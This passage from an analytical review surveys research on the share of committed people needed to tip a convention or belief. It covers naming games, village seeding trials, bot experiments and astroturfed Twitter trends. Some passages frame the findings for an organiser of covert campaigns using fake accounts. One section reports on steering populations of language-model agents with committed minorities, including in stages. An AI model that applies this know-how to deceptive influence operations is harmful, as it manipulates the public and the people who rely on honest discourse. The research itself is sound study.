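The confederates also did not make switching profitable. In a group of 24 with six confederates, a player who kept the old name would match 17 of the other 23 members and earn an average of nearly five cents a round. The first player to switch would match only the six confederates and lose the same amount. A player who knew the make-up of the group would therefore have kept the old name. The group tipped because players met one partner at a time and had to guess what the rest were doing.

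### How memory sets the tipping point

In the researchers' model, people remember the names their last M partners used and choose the most common one. When a quarter of partners use the new name, most people still remember mainly the old one. A few happen to meet several confederates in quick succession and switch, which makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else.

Whether this process sustains itself depends on M, because a short memory is more likely to contain mostly the new name by chance. Suppose that a quarter of all choices are for the new name and that people toss a coin when their memories are evenly split. About 16% of people will choose the new name next if they remember four rounds, about 3% if they remember 12, and fewer than one in a million if they remember 100.

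Putting these responses into the critical-mass equation gives a critical share of 11.1% for a memory of four, 24.2% for a memory of 12 and about 39% for a memory of 100. The response for a memory of four is exactly the S-shaped curve of the earlier worked example. Simulations by Centola and colleagues gave similar thresholds of more than 10%, 24.2% and about 40%. The model with a memory of 12 also correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices. The model implies that if the screen had shown accurate totals for the whole group, the confederates would have had to make up nearly half the group.

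The critical share also depends on how much people value each option. If they value the new option twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% is enough in the simulations. If they value the old one twice as much, the equation puts the critical share at about 43%. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% "is not expected to be a universal value".

The confederates kept typing the new name until the experiment ended, so the experiment did not test whether the rest of the group would keep using it without them. In the model, a fully converted group would keep using it, because nobody would remember any other name.

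### Predictions of 10% and less

An earlier model produced a much lower figure. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) assumed that each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. A randomly chosen speaker voices one opinion to a listener. If the listener already holds it, both people drop the other opinion. If not, the listener adds it. A committed minority always voices A, while everyone else starts with B.

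The critical share in this model is 9.8%. Just below it, about 65% of the population still hold only B. A finite group below the critical share will eventually flip by chance, but the expected wait grows exponentially with its size, so a large group would practically never flip. Above the critical share, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

The threshold is lower because people in this model are quick to give up an old opinion. Someone who has always held B can drop it after hearing A twice in a row. Centola and colleagues kept the rest of the model but had people follow the majority of what they remembered, and the threshold rose to about 24%. The players in their experiment behaved more like the people in this second version. Xie and colleagues recommend their model for opinions that people lose little by changing, which doesn't fit an experiment where players earned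 money each time their names matched.

Both calculations assume that seeds are no more active than anyone else. In the model from *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a minority of highly active members could be about ten times smaller than one chosen at random and still have the same effect. An organiser whose accounts post all day may therefore need far fewer of them than either calculation gives. Partisan divisions in the model made an existing consensus harder to overturn.

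An even smaller minority can succeed in the model from *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), where people talk in groups as well as pairs and may remember both names even after a group has agreed on one. The researchers ran the model on the recorded contacts of 327 people at a French high school. When a group that could agree had a 34% chance of dropping the other name, one committed person (0.3% of the school) converted everyone in 95% of runs. In a comparison run where such groups always dropped the other name, the minority failed to spread its name.

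Reluctance to change can help a minority, because people who pick up the new name do not lose it in their next conversation with the majority. More people come to know the new name, until it can compete with the old one. If people are too reluctant, though, neither name disappears. In simulations on six real contact networks, a committed minority of 3% won everyone over when the chance of dropping the other name was 41%, but at 28% both names stayed in use.

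Iacopini and colleagues wanted to explain why estimates of critical mass vary so much. One of those estimates, from a study of changes in English and Spanish, put the committed minority at 0.3%. Their model shows that such a figure is possible, but not that real groups have the degree of reluctance this requires. The researchers acknowledge that all their results come from one theoretical framework.

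### Groups that want to change

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied groups whose members, unlike the players in the face-naming game, had a reason to change but were afraid to go first. They divided 1,020 participants into 54 "societies", nearly all with 20 members. In each period, every participant met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. One by one, they began to earn more from green, until practically everyone would have benefited from a switch. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was largest for people whose colour few others were using.

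The researchers varied the tipping threshold and planted no supporters of green. The threshold is the share of members choosing green at which another member is better off joining them, even if that member does not expect to influence anyone else. It equals 0.5 − 0.5b/p, where b is the extra reward for choosing the preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty. The threshold is 43% when b is 14% of p, and 30% when b is 40% of p. The researchers' simulations predicted that enough people would go first if the threshold was below about 35%, and that change would quickly become unlikely above that.

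The results appear in the researchers' own summary, VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit or smaller penalty | 30% or 23% | 11 of 12 |
| Members learned what others preferred | 43% | 10 of 12 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | varied | 1 of 6 |

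The model correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of societies across all conditions. In the baseline, no more than 20% of members ever chose green, although nearly all would eventually have been better off if everyone had. Letting members set the penalty themselves hardly helped. Supporters of blue set high penalties to punish deviation, and supporters of green then did the same to avoid the cost of a failed transition.

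Information about other people's preferences worked almost as well as a lower threshold. Some societies learned from the instructions how preferences had typically developed in other societies, and others held a poll once most members were likely to prefer green. Neither measure changed the payoffs or added committed supporters. An organiser may therefore achieve more by convincing people that a silent majority already agrees than by adding a few loud supporters. But this information was true and the people who received it wanted the change, so the result does not show that a false poll would move people who are happy with things as they are.

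### Why other studies also arrive at 25%

*The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) seems to confirm the figure of a quarter. This review compared 86 results from 13 papers, including the face-naming and blue-green experiments. In the 59 cases where a minority behaviour became the majority behaviour, the average tipping point was about 24% in models and 27% or 28% in experiments and historical data. Tipping was possible anywhere from 10% to 43%, and some groups never tipped.

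The review, however, defines the tipping point as the share of adopters when adoption is accelerating fastest, not as the share seeded. Its figure includes everyone the seeds have already won over, and in most of the models the seeds were less than 5% of the population. The two shares can differ greatly. In the earlier worked example, seeding 12% was enough to tip the group, but adoption accelerated fastest at roughly 60%. The cluster near 25% therefore suggests that a new behaviour often takes off when around a quarter of the group supports it, whether those supporters are seeds or converts. It is only weak evidence that an organiser has to seed a quarter of the group. Everall and colleagues also say that a universal critical mass is not guaranteed.

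### From names to beliefs

A player could type "Mary" to earn ten cents without believing that the woman in the photograph was called Mary. The experiment measured copied behaviour where neither name was true and players earned money only for matching. Factual beliefs are different because people have their own evidence, and being wrong can harm them even when everyone else is wrong too.

The naming game is a better model of what people are willing to say than of what they believe. Whether someone uses a disputed term or voices a doubt at work depends partly on what others will accept, and a persistent minority might shift what is acceptable without changing what anyone thinks. Centola and colleagues suggest applying their results to China's "50c party", people the government pays to post on social media. According to research they cite, these posters celebrate national pride and draw attention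 away from grievances. The posters are trying to change what people talk about, which is closer to a convention than to a belief.

Political opinions raise a further problem, because many people hold them regardless of what others think. Everall and colleagues reproduce data from a study that asked 4,086 people in the United States what share of others would have to support affirmative action before they would support it themselves. The answers clustered at the extremes, with many people for or against it whatever others did. Seeds can influence only the people in between, so where that group is small, even a large committed minority may win over few people.

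The naming experiment shows only that about a quarter of a small group can overturn a habit nobody cares about for its own sake, when members see only their own encounters. The figure would probably be lower for a claim people already want to believe and higher for one that conflicts with what they know or with their political identity, but neither this experiment nor the blue-green one measured such beliefs.

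### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied the same question in groups of language-model agents playing a version of the naming game. Baronchelli had also worked on the face-naming experiment. Each agent's prompt contained the rules and the agent's recent rounds and score. Agents chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Once all the agents were using one letter, the researchers made some of them always give the other, and looked for the smallest number that would make the rest switch.

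| Model | Agents in group | Needed to replace M with Q | Needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Most of the agents remembered five rounds. People who followed the majority of their last five encounters would tip when about 16.5% of the group was committed, in either direction, according to the critical-mass equation. The models' tipping points ranged from zero, where the group abandoned Q without any committed agents, to 67%.

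The direction mattered because most of the models leaned towards M. Single agents with no history chose the two letters about equally often, but groups of Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 agents that also started with no history settled on M in all 40 runs. The preference appeared only when agents had mixed experiences. After two failed rounds in which it had played M and then Q, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 85% of the time. After playing Q and then M instead, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

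The figures are approximate, since the researchers ran each test only ten times, or three times for Llama 3, and mostly gave groups 30 rounds to flip. But Flint, Aiello and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a larger study, *Indirect tipping* (2026), which tested four other models with sets of colours, shapes, letters and words for emotions. In a large population of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3% could replace one emotion word with another, while the reverse change required more than 63%. For a different pair of words, the figures were 21% and 29%. The critical share also varied with population size before levelling off in large populations, so a threshold measured with 24 agents may not apply to thousands. Flint and colleagues also found that an attacker can sometimes move a resistant population in stages.

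These numbers are relevant to groups of AI agents but should not be read as estimates for people. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat their agents as substitutes for human participants, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes social simulation with language models as "still unreliable". The numbers also make it harder to think of critical mass as a fixed property of groups, because with the same rules, number of agents and memory, the critical mass depended on which option was already in place.

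### Claims that outlast their seeds

Letters are neither true nor false, so the naming game cannot show when an agent will accept a claim. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested this in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, using forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast and that the rest had not yet given a view. The agent had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE, and they calculated the probability of each answer from the model's output. The agent's threshold was the number of accepting peers at which it was equally likely to adopt or decline.

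With Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, a plausible forecast needed about 3 endorsements from experts to become acceptable, but 9.4 (an interpolated figure) from unreliable peers. Less plausible forecasts needed more support. With a second model, Mistral-7B, even ten unreliable peers were not enough for a plausible forecast. An organiser therefore could not assume that many unreliable sources would replace a few reliable ones.

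The agent's assigned personality had an even larger effect. Agents with a credulous persona accepted plausible and implausible forecasts after one endorsement, while those with a hardened, sceptical persona never accepted any. Even the standard prompt described a reasonable person who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless it is clearly false. The instructions therefore partly set the threshold, and an agent without them might respond quite differently.

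They then connected 30 agents in a network, where each agent responded to the share of its neighbours who believed the forecast. For forecasts of intermediate plausibility, the same starting conditions sometimes led to widespread belief and sometimes to very little. Belief reached an average of 67% of agents in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be connected to one another, and 43% in nearly random networks with the same number of links. Theories of complex contagion would predict wider spread in clustered networks.

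To test for hysteresis, Banerjee and Moghaddas gradually increased the share of permanent believers and then reduced it to zero. Ordinary agents could abandon the forecast at any step, but once the group had reached a consensus, the consensus sustained itself even after the last permanent believer was gone. The difference between the pressure needed to establish a belief and to maintain it was largest for implausible forecasts, which were hard to establish but then persisted as firmly as the others.

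The researchers found the same pattern with Mistral-7B and with claims about the next day's commute into Boston, except that Mistral accepted plausible forecasts so readily that there was hardly any resistance to overcome. Two small models and 30 agents are a narrow basis for predictions about larger systems, and the researchers caution that factual or morally charged claims may behave differently. The agents could not check the forecasts, and no rival claim was circulating. The consensus persisted after the seeds were removed, but the experiment did not test whether a correction would undo it.

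## How many first adopters villages and online networks needed

Health workers and agriculture ministries also seed new behaviours in the hope that other people will spread them, and they do it openly. Researchers who work with them can collect data that covert campaigns rarely leave. They can vary the number of first adopters from village to village, or keep the number the same and change where they are placed, and then count how many other people take up the behaviour.

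### Health advice in Honduras

Most such trials use one fixed number of seeds. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, seeded 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100% of a village's households. Their trial covered 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages in western Honduras. Community health workers visited the seeded households about once a month for 22 months and taught them about prenatal care, newborn care, breastfeeding, diarrhoea and family planning. Shortly after the visits ended, a separate team surveyed visited and unvisited households on 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and practices.

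In some villages the researchers picked the seed households at random. In others they used friendship nomination, where they picked a random household and then seeded one of its social contacts. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, because popular people appear on many lists of friends. The researchers could therefore find well-connected households without mapping the whole network.

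Some of the advice reached households that nobody had visited. Of the 44 practices in the survey, 10 changed detectably in the visited households, 11 among their direct contacts and 10 among households further away. Knowledge spread more readily than practices, and most practices showed no detectable overall effect.

Even when health workers visited every household in a village, many people were not persuaded. In those villages, 50.7% of people knew that babies should have only breast milk for their first six months, compared with 29.5% in villages without visits. For treating diarrhoea with zinc, the figures were 75.5% and 68.7%. Seeds in the critical-mass models have already adopted the belief and never abandon it, whereas a seed in Honduras was a household that someone had tried to persuade, often without success. Seeding 30% of households in this trial is therefore much weaker than starting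 with 30% committed believers.

Airoldi and Christakis report a different kind of threshold from the tipping point of about 25% in the face-naming experiment. Theirs is the share of households seeded at which a village's answers became statistically indistinguishable from those in fully seeded villages. For the belief that a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child, that share was 32%, whether seeds were random or nominated. For the belief that fathers should come along to prenatal appointments, it was 39% with random seeds and 32% with nominated ones. Further seeds add little above the threshold, but the programme may still have an effect below it.

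These thresholds are also less precise than they look. Each combination of method and intermediate share had only 11 villages, and the data were noisy, so a real difference could easily go undetected. For 84 of the 117 measures, the visits had no clear effect on the visited households. On those measures, a lightly seeded village could match a fully seeded one even if nothing had spread.

Higher seeding shares helped practices more than knowledge, as one would expect if people want to see several neighbours do something before they try it. It is unclear whether they helped easy or hard changes more. According to the article's text, higher shares were especially effective for outcomes that were easier to change, but according to the caption of the corresponding graph, the opposite is true.

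The choice of seeds made a modest difference. Nominated seeds did measurably better than random ones on 34 of the 117 measures, where they reduced the share of households needed by an average of 7.4 percentage points. That is about four households in an average village, which had about 57 participating households. The average reduction across 113 measures, counting only the effect on unvisited households, was 1.5 points, or less than one household. The reduction was larger in villages with few seeds. Nomination also helped more with outcomes that were easy to change, although the correlation was only 0.20 across all measures and 0.44 among practices.

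In a follow-up study, *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks*, Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues (2025) report that the programme also changed who interacted with whom. Some advice may therefore have passed between people who had no tie when the researchers mapped the networks.

### Two farmers per village in Malawi

The Honduran trial mainly varied how many seeds a village had. In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021), Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues kept the number at two and varied who the seeds were. Government advisers in 200 Malawian villages trained two farmers in each in pit planting, a method of sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Only 9 of 4,004 farmers had used it the previous year. Pit planting raised yields by 44% for the trained farmers who adopted it, but digging the pits is hard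 work at first.

The researchers divided the villages into four equal groups. In the first, the advisers chose the two farmers as they normally would. In the second, the researchers assumed complex contagion, where most farmers need to know two informed people, and used a map of the village network to find the best pair, usually two central farmers with many contacts in common. In the third, they assumed simple contagion and usually got one central farmer and one on the edge of the network. In the fourth, they again assumed complex contagion but used the distance between homes instead of the network map, which tended to select poorer and less connected farmers.

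| How the two seeds were chosen | Villages with any other adopter, year 2 | Same, year 3 | Other farmers adopting, year 2 | Same, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the advisers | 42% | 54% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| For complex contagion | 67% | 85% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| For simple contagion | 58% | 73% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| By distance between homes | 53% | 73% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

The figures in the last three rows are the result for the advisers' choice plus each group's estimated effect. Those for year 3 leave out one of the three districts, so the growth between the two years is approximate.

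When the advisers chose the seeds, nearly half the villages had no adopters besides the seeds after three years. The survey covered about 24 households per village besides the seeds and their potential replacements, so it probably missed a few adopters, but spread clearly failed often. Choosing two central farmers as seeds substantially reduced the risk of failure. The evidence that this worked better than choosing one central and one distant farmer is weaker, because the differences between those two groups could be due to chance. By year 3, the differences in adoption rates among all four groups could also be due to chance.

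Beaman and colleagues use an imaginary network of eight farmers, two of whom are trained as seeds, to show why placement could matter so much. If one informed contact is enough, 70% of the possible pairs of seeds inform everyone within two rounds. If farmers need two informed contacts, 40% of the pairs inform nobody else because the two seeds have no contacts in common, however many contacts each has. Even the best pairs then reach only three of the other six farmers.

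Several results from the real villages fit the case in which farmers needed two contacts. If one contact was enough, the simulations predicted that at least 85% of villages would have other adopters by year 2. If farmers needed two, they predicted 70% for villages seeded with pairs of central farmers and less than half for the rest, which is much closer to the results in the table. In the first year, farmers who knew both seeds were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than farmers who knew neither, while knowing one seed made almost no difference. In the second year, knowing both raised adoption by 3.9 percentage points and knowing one raised it by 1.2, but the gap between these two effects could be due to chance.

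Only 30% of the trained farmers used pit planting in the first year, even though adopters received a gift worth eight dollars. The average village therefore started with two trained farmers but fewer than one who used the method. Some failures may have come from a shortage of visible adopters as well as from poor placement.

Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, tested more directly whether a second contact matters. They analysed a country-wide marketing experiment in which a company encouraged either one or two of a person's friends to share a coupon for mobile data, and they also found evidence of complex contagion. A data coupon is neither controversial nor difficult to use, so the need for several contacts is not limited to risky or laborious behaviour.

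### Clustered and random networks

Researchers in Honduras and Malawi used existing networks, but Centola (2010) built his own for *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites, gave them anonymous profiles and placed them in online communities where they could learn that their contacts had joined a health forum. Some communities had clustered networks, and others had networks with random ties.

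The behaviour spread farther and faster in the clustered networks, and people were much more likely to adopt it when several contacts had done so. In a cluster, the first adopters share contacts, who then hear about the forum more than once. According to MIT News, researchers often regarded the extra ties within clusters as redundant for spreading information.

Clustering the seeds does not always help, however. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) describes a conflict between reinforcing a message and reaching new people. Its simulations compare seeds who are neighbours with seeds scattered at random. In clustered networks, scattering the seeds reduced the spread when people seldom adopted after a single contact. In random networks it helped slightly, because scattered seeds together had more contacts and so more chances to spread adoption. The best arrangement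 depends on how often one contact is enough, which an organiser seldom knows in advance.

### A few more seeds at random

Mapping a network is expensive, and adding seeds may be cheap. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi asked in *Just a Few Seeds More* (2018) how many extra seeds, chosen at random, would be needed to match a perfectly chosen set. In their simplest example, one central person knows everybody and the others know only that person. Each informed person has a 50% chance of passing the message to each contact.

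Seeding the central person informs about half the network. One random seed is almost certainly somebody else, who informs the central person half the time, so it reaches about a quarter of the network on average. With x random seeds, the central person hears the message with probability 1 − (1/2)^x, so six random seeds reach about 98% as many people as one perfectly placed seed. Popular people are easy to reach because they have so many contacts.

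The researchers proved a similar result for large random networks. It depends on c × d, where c is the probability of passing on the message to a given contact and d is the average number of contacts. This product is essentially the reproduction number. When it is above 1, random seeding needs only a tiny number of extra seeds, relative to the size of the network, to match the reach of an organiser who knows in advance who will talk to whom. When it is 1 or less, even that organiser reaches only a negligible share of a large network. In a simulation with 1,000 people and a product of 1.5, seven random seeds reached at least 95% as many people as five perfectly chosen ones. The published version, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), supports the argument with further random networks and simulations on real ones.

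The small savings from friendship nomination in Honduras fit this argument. In most cases, a programme could have achieved the same result without it by visiting a few more households.

The argument for random seeding weakens when people need several adopting contacts before they adopt, as Akbarpour and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 1,000 people have ten random contacts each. With ten random seeds, about 95 other people have at least one seed among their contacts, but only about four have two or more. Doubling the seeds to 20 roughly doubles the first group, to about 180, and quadruples the second, to about 16. Random seeding can therefore still work for complex contagion if a large enough share of people are seeded, but it takes many more seeds, whereas simple contagion takes only a few more.

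The two teams read the Malawi results differently. Akbarpour and colleagues point out that pit planting hardly spread beyond the seeds, and their theory allows targeting to outperform random seeding in such cases. Beaman and colleagues reply that farmers talked enough for a simple contagion to take off. In each year, about 18% of respondents reported discussing pit planting with a given trained farmer, compared with 13% or 14% for similar untrained farmers. They calculate that even if the training caused only that difference, random seeds should have started a cascade if one contact was enough. This is a good argument about the spread of information but a weaker one about adoption, since a farmer can understand pit planting and still decide that it is too much digging.

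Popular people can also be poor seeds for behaviours that need reinforcement. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, simulated 100 people with an average of seven contacts each, who adopted a behaviour once 15% of their contacts had. Seeding the best-connected 10% converted everybody when ties were random, but only slightly more than half when a few people held most of the ties. The contacts of those few people have few ties to one another, so they cannot reinforce the behaviour among themselves.

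Hsiao and Christakis looked for the same pattern in 18 of the 32 Honduran villages from an earlier trial, which promoted chlorine for drinking water and multivitamins. In these 18, the seeds were the 5% of people whom others named most often. Villagers used fewer of their chlorine vouchers where a few people held more of the ties, but vitamins showed no such decline. The researchers treat chlorine as the behaviour with the higher threshold because fewer people took it up, about 55% compared with 61% to 74% for vitamins. But people may simply have liked chlorine less, and there were only nine villages for each product.

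### From trusted neighbours to fake accounts

When people adopt a behaviour only after seeing several others do so, deceptive seeds also work better if they share contacts, provided that people take them for independent individuals. For example, 20 fake accounts in one small forum may achieve more than 200 scattered across a large platform. If the forum's members realise that one organiser runs all 20 accounts, they will treat them as one source at most.

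Fake accounts start without the relationships that the village seeds already had. Households in the Honduran trial had an average of nearly eight close social connections, and friendship nomination selected people whom others named as friends or confidants. An organiser can slowly build ties for a fake account or persuade real people to carry the message, but either way each seed takes far more work than creating an account. The effect of seeding 5% of a village with known neighbours therefore can't be used to predict the effect of 5% fake accounts.

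The village seeds also had true and useful advice to pass on. A farmer who doubted it could look at a neighbour's maize, and the next harvest would have exposed a false claim about yields. Many political rumours are never tested this way, so visible results neither help them spread nor quickly refute them.

The number of contacts a person needs before accepting a false claim probably depends on what accepting it involves. In the learning model of Beaman and colleagues, thresholds rise when the expected benefit is small or the information is unreliable. They suggest that simple facts, such as whether a firm is hiring, may need only one contact. A false news item that people lose nothing by repeating may also need only one. The organiser would then gain little from choosing the first adopters carefully, and the spread would depend almost entirely on how many people pass the item on. Accepting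 a claim that means refusing a vaccine or breaking with friends would be more like adopting pit planting.

Centola's health forum is the closest of these experiments to a covert campaign, because strangers with anonymous profiles influenced one another. But the participants had chosen to join a health community, the contacts whose choices they saw were real people, and they only had to sign up for a forum. The Honduran survey came closer to measuring belief because it asked people what they thought was right, but after 22 months of health visits some of them may only have learned which answer the visitors wanted.

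## Bots and coordinated accounts on Twitter and Reddit

Fake accounts can partly make up for their lack of relationships by collecting followers first. *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 39 automated Twitter accounts that students in Denmark had designed to look like people living around San Francisco. By November 2014 the bots had about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed more than one bot. Over two and a half weeks, the bots introduced eight hashtags that were new to Twitter. Most were benign, such as those encouraging people to get a flu shot or high-five a stranger, and one carried a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. The number of bots was about 0.16% of the number of followers, or more if the follower total counts some people twice.

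Each bot posted two tweets of its own about a hashtag and then reposted tweets by other bots and by real users. The researchers recorded which followers retweeted any of these tweets. They could not tell which tweets a follower had seen, so they assumed that followers saw each one with probability q and repeated the analysis for a range of values of q.

They then compared two models. In the simple-contagion model, every tweet a follower sees has the same independent chance ρ of producing a retweet. If q is the chance of seeing a given tweet, the chance of a retweet after N tweets is 1 − (1 − ρq)^N. In the complex-contagion model, the chance of a retweet depends only on how many different bots the follower sees tweets from, and it follows an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply near a threshold. Suppose q is 0.2 and five tweets about a hashtag appear in someone's feed. The simple model predicts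 the same result whether one bot wrote all five or five bots wrote one each, because the person sees one tweet on average in both cases. The complex model can predict different results, because the person has a 26% chance of seeing tweets from at least two bots if five bots wrote them and no chance if one bot did.

The complex model fitted the data better at every value of q, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The chance of a retweet rose with the number of different bots a follower had seen, though the researchers published the rates only as a graph. The simple model underestimated retweets at low numbers of exposures and overestimated them at high numbers. Repeated exposure to the same account therefore seems to have had less effect than exposure to a new one.

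The evidence for a threshold is weaker, because the researchers did not test a third possibility, in which each additional bot has an independent chance of producing a retweet. They also did not randomly assign who followed several bots, and people who readily follow strangers back may also retweet more readily.

The experiment cannot show whether any hashtag became self-sustaining, because the bots kept reposting real users' tweets while it ran, and Mønsted and colleagues do not report what happened after the bots stopped. Users could also retweet the Banksy rumour without believing it. The bots ran on simple scripts, so the results may not apply to AI-run personas that can hold a conversation.

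### Awards from people and bots on Reddit

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small gesture of approval could make people more active. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave one-dollar symbolic awards to people who had written new Reddit posts or comments. Each award came from an account that either looked human or introduced itself as a bot, with a message that praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. With a control group that received nothing, this made nine groups and 2,442 observations.

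None of the eight kinds of award increased how much recipients wrote in the next 12 hours. There was also little sign that the awards led to extra votes or replies from other users. Recipients' later contributions got more votes after a human-looking account had praised their morals, but that difference disappears under stricter statistical tests. Many recipients did send a private thank-you message, more often to the human-looking account than to the bot.

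Recipients of lottery awards from the bot wrote fewer contributions than the control group (p = 0.027) and fewer words (p = 0.009). The researchers had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected figures. Correcting for just the eight comparisons with the control group would require a p-value below about 0.006, so these differences may be due to chance. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a weak positive effect, as Oda and colleagues acknowledge.

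An earlier Reddit experiment found that awards did encourage people to contribute. It used anonymous awards and larger groups, and it took place before Reddit replaced its award system, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. The later result is a reason to doubt that every small push will start a chain, but it is weak evidence about the spread of claims because the awards came with no request to pass on a message.

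### Manufactured trends in India

Organisers can also target the software that decides what people see. Twitter's trending list showed everyone in a country or region the same popular hashtags, including ones that nobody they followed had used. A sudden burst of posts could put a hashtag on the list. As with early votes on Reddit, the planted posts then mattered mainly because they made the hashtag more visible.

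For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined 664 public WhatsApp groups that supported the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) before India's 2019 general election. They found 75 campaigns in which organisers asked members to tweet a particular hashtag at a set time and supplied tweets to copy. Of these hashtags, 69 reached the nationwide trending list. On average, only 141 people per campaign copied the supplied tweets.

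One campaign promoted a hashtag praising the strength of the prime minister, Narendra Modi. It was due to start at 9 a.m., and by 9.05 some 68 users had posted almost 500 of the tweets the campaign supplied. By 9.30 the hashtag had 4,800 tweets and was trending across India, where it continued to trend until 5 p.m. By the end of the day it had 46,000 tweets, and 416 users had posted supplied tweets.

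Most of the campaigns reached Twitter's trending list after about 5,000 tweets in half an hour, including retweets and tweets from people who joined in on their own. India had about 34 million Twitter users, so the 141 participants made up a seeding share of roughly 0.0004%. This is far below any critical mass in the models because the organisers only needed a large enough burst of tweets to trigger Twitter's ranking software, which then displayed the hashtag to millions of people for about ten hours.

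By the end of a trend, the hashtags averaged 42,400 tweets, or about 300 for each person who copied the supplied text. This ratio overstates the number of organic tweets per seed. Organisers asked volunteers to reword the tweets, and the count of 141 leaves out those who did so thoroughly. Volunteers also retweeted one another, and party accounts with millions of followers joined in. Nobody has separated the tweets from these accounts from those of people who came across the hashtag by chance. A few very large campaigns also seem to have raised the average, since a later analysis of the same data gives a median of 5,268 tweets.

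The volunteers were real people, and Jakesch and colleagues found no sign that anyone paid them. Most took part in only one or two campaigns, but 3% took part in more than five and posted 21% of the supplied tweets. Many of the most frequent participants described themselves as members of the BJP's social media arm or of allied organisations. The volunteers' support was genuine, but organisers hidden from other Twitter users set the timing and supplied much of the wording.

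### Fake trends in Turkey

In Turkey, organisers reached Twitter's trending list without any supporters. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) found that operators had been using fake and hijacked accounts since 2015 to post a chosen phrase in a burst and delete the tweets within minutes. Twitter's software still counted the deleted tweets. The researchers identified more than 19,000 fake trends and at least 108,000 accounts that had helped to create them. These trends made up at least 47% of the daily top five in Turkey.

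What happened next depended heavily on the phrase. Elmas and colleagues compare three examples:

| What the fake trend promoted | What the public did |
|---|---|
| A candidate in the 2019 rerun of the Istanbul election | Popular users adopted the slogan and got many retweets |
| A café in the city of Samsun | Nobody joined in |
| A demand that Syrians leave Turkey | The slogan drew wide attention and caused controversy |

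The researchers worked from a 1% sample of tweets, so they may have missed a few posts about the café, but similar seeding still produced a national argument in one case and nothing noticeable in another. The election and migration slogans concerned subjects people already cared about. Some of the people who tweeted the anti-Syrian slogan were probably objecting to it, which would make it more popular on the list without adding believers.

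### How many tweets the list itself produced

A high tweet count does not show how much the trending list contributed. During a major football match, for instance, people tweet because the match is happening, and those tweets put it on the list. Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, avoided much of this problem by studying 418 hashtags from Turkey and the 75 from the Indian campaigns, all of them fake trends with no outside event behind them.

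The researchers first removed the organisers' own tweets. They could recognise these in India because they had the supplied texts, and in Turkey because the operators tweeted nonsensical strings of words and then deleted them. They then checked whether each remaining user followed someone who had already tweeted the hashtag. If so, they assumed the user had learned of it from that person, and if not, from the trending list. Finally, they measured how much the number of tweets jumped when the hashtag reached the list.

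Their model of the jump was

log E(Y) = α + λD + τt + γDt + βE + ξ.

Here E(Y) is the expected number of tweets in a five-minute period, and t is time. D is 0 before the hashtag trends and 1 afterwards. E is the number of tweets from people whose contacts had already used the hashtag, α is a constant, and ξ accounts for some hashtags being more popular than others throughout. The terms in t account for growth already under way and for a change in that growth once the hashtag was trending. λ measures the immediate effect of the trending list, which multiplies the expected number of tweets by e^λ.

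In Turkey λ was 0.823, an increase of about 128%. In India it was 0.506, or about 66%. Because the hashtags had few tweets to begin with, the increase amounted to roughly one extra tweet a minute, and it faded quickly. Reaching the top ten in Turkey added about 4% more, which could be due to chance. The Indian estimate is less certain because the researchers knew only to within an hour when each hashtag had started trending. Leaving out that hour barely changed the estimate but widened the margin of error enough to include no effect.

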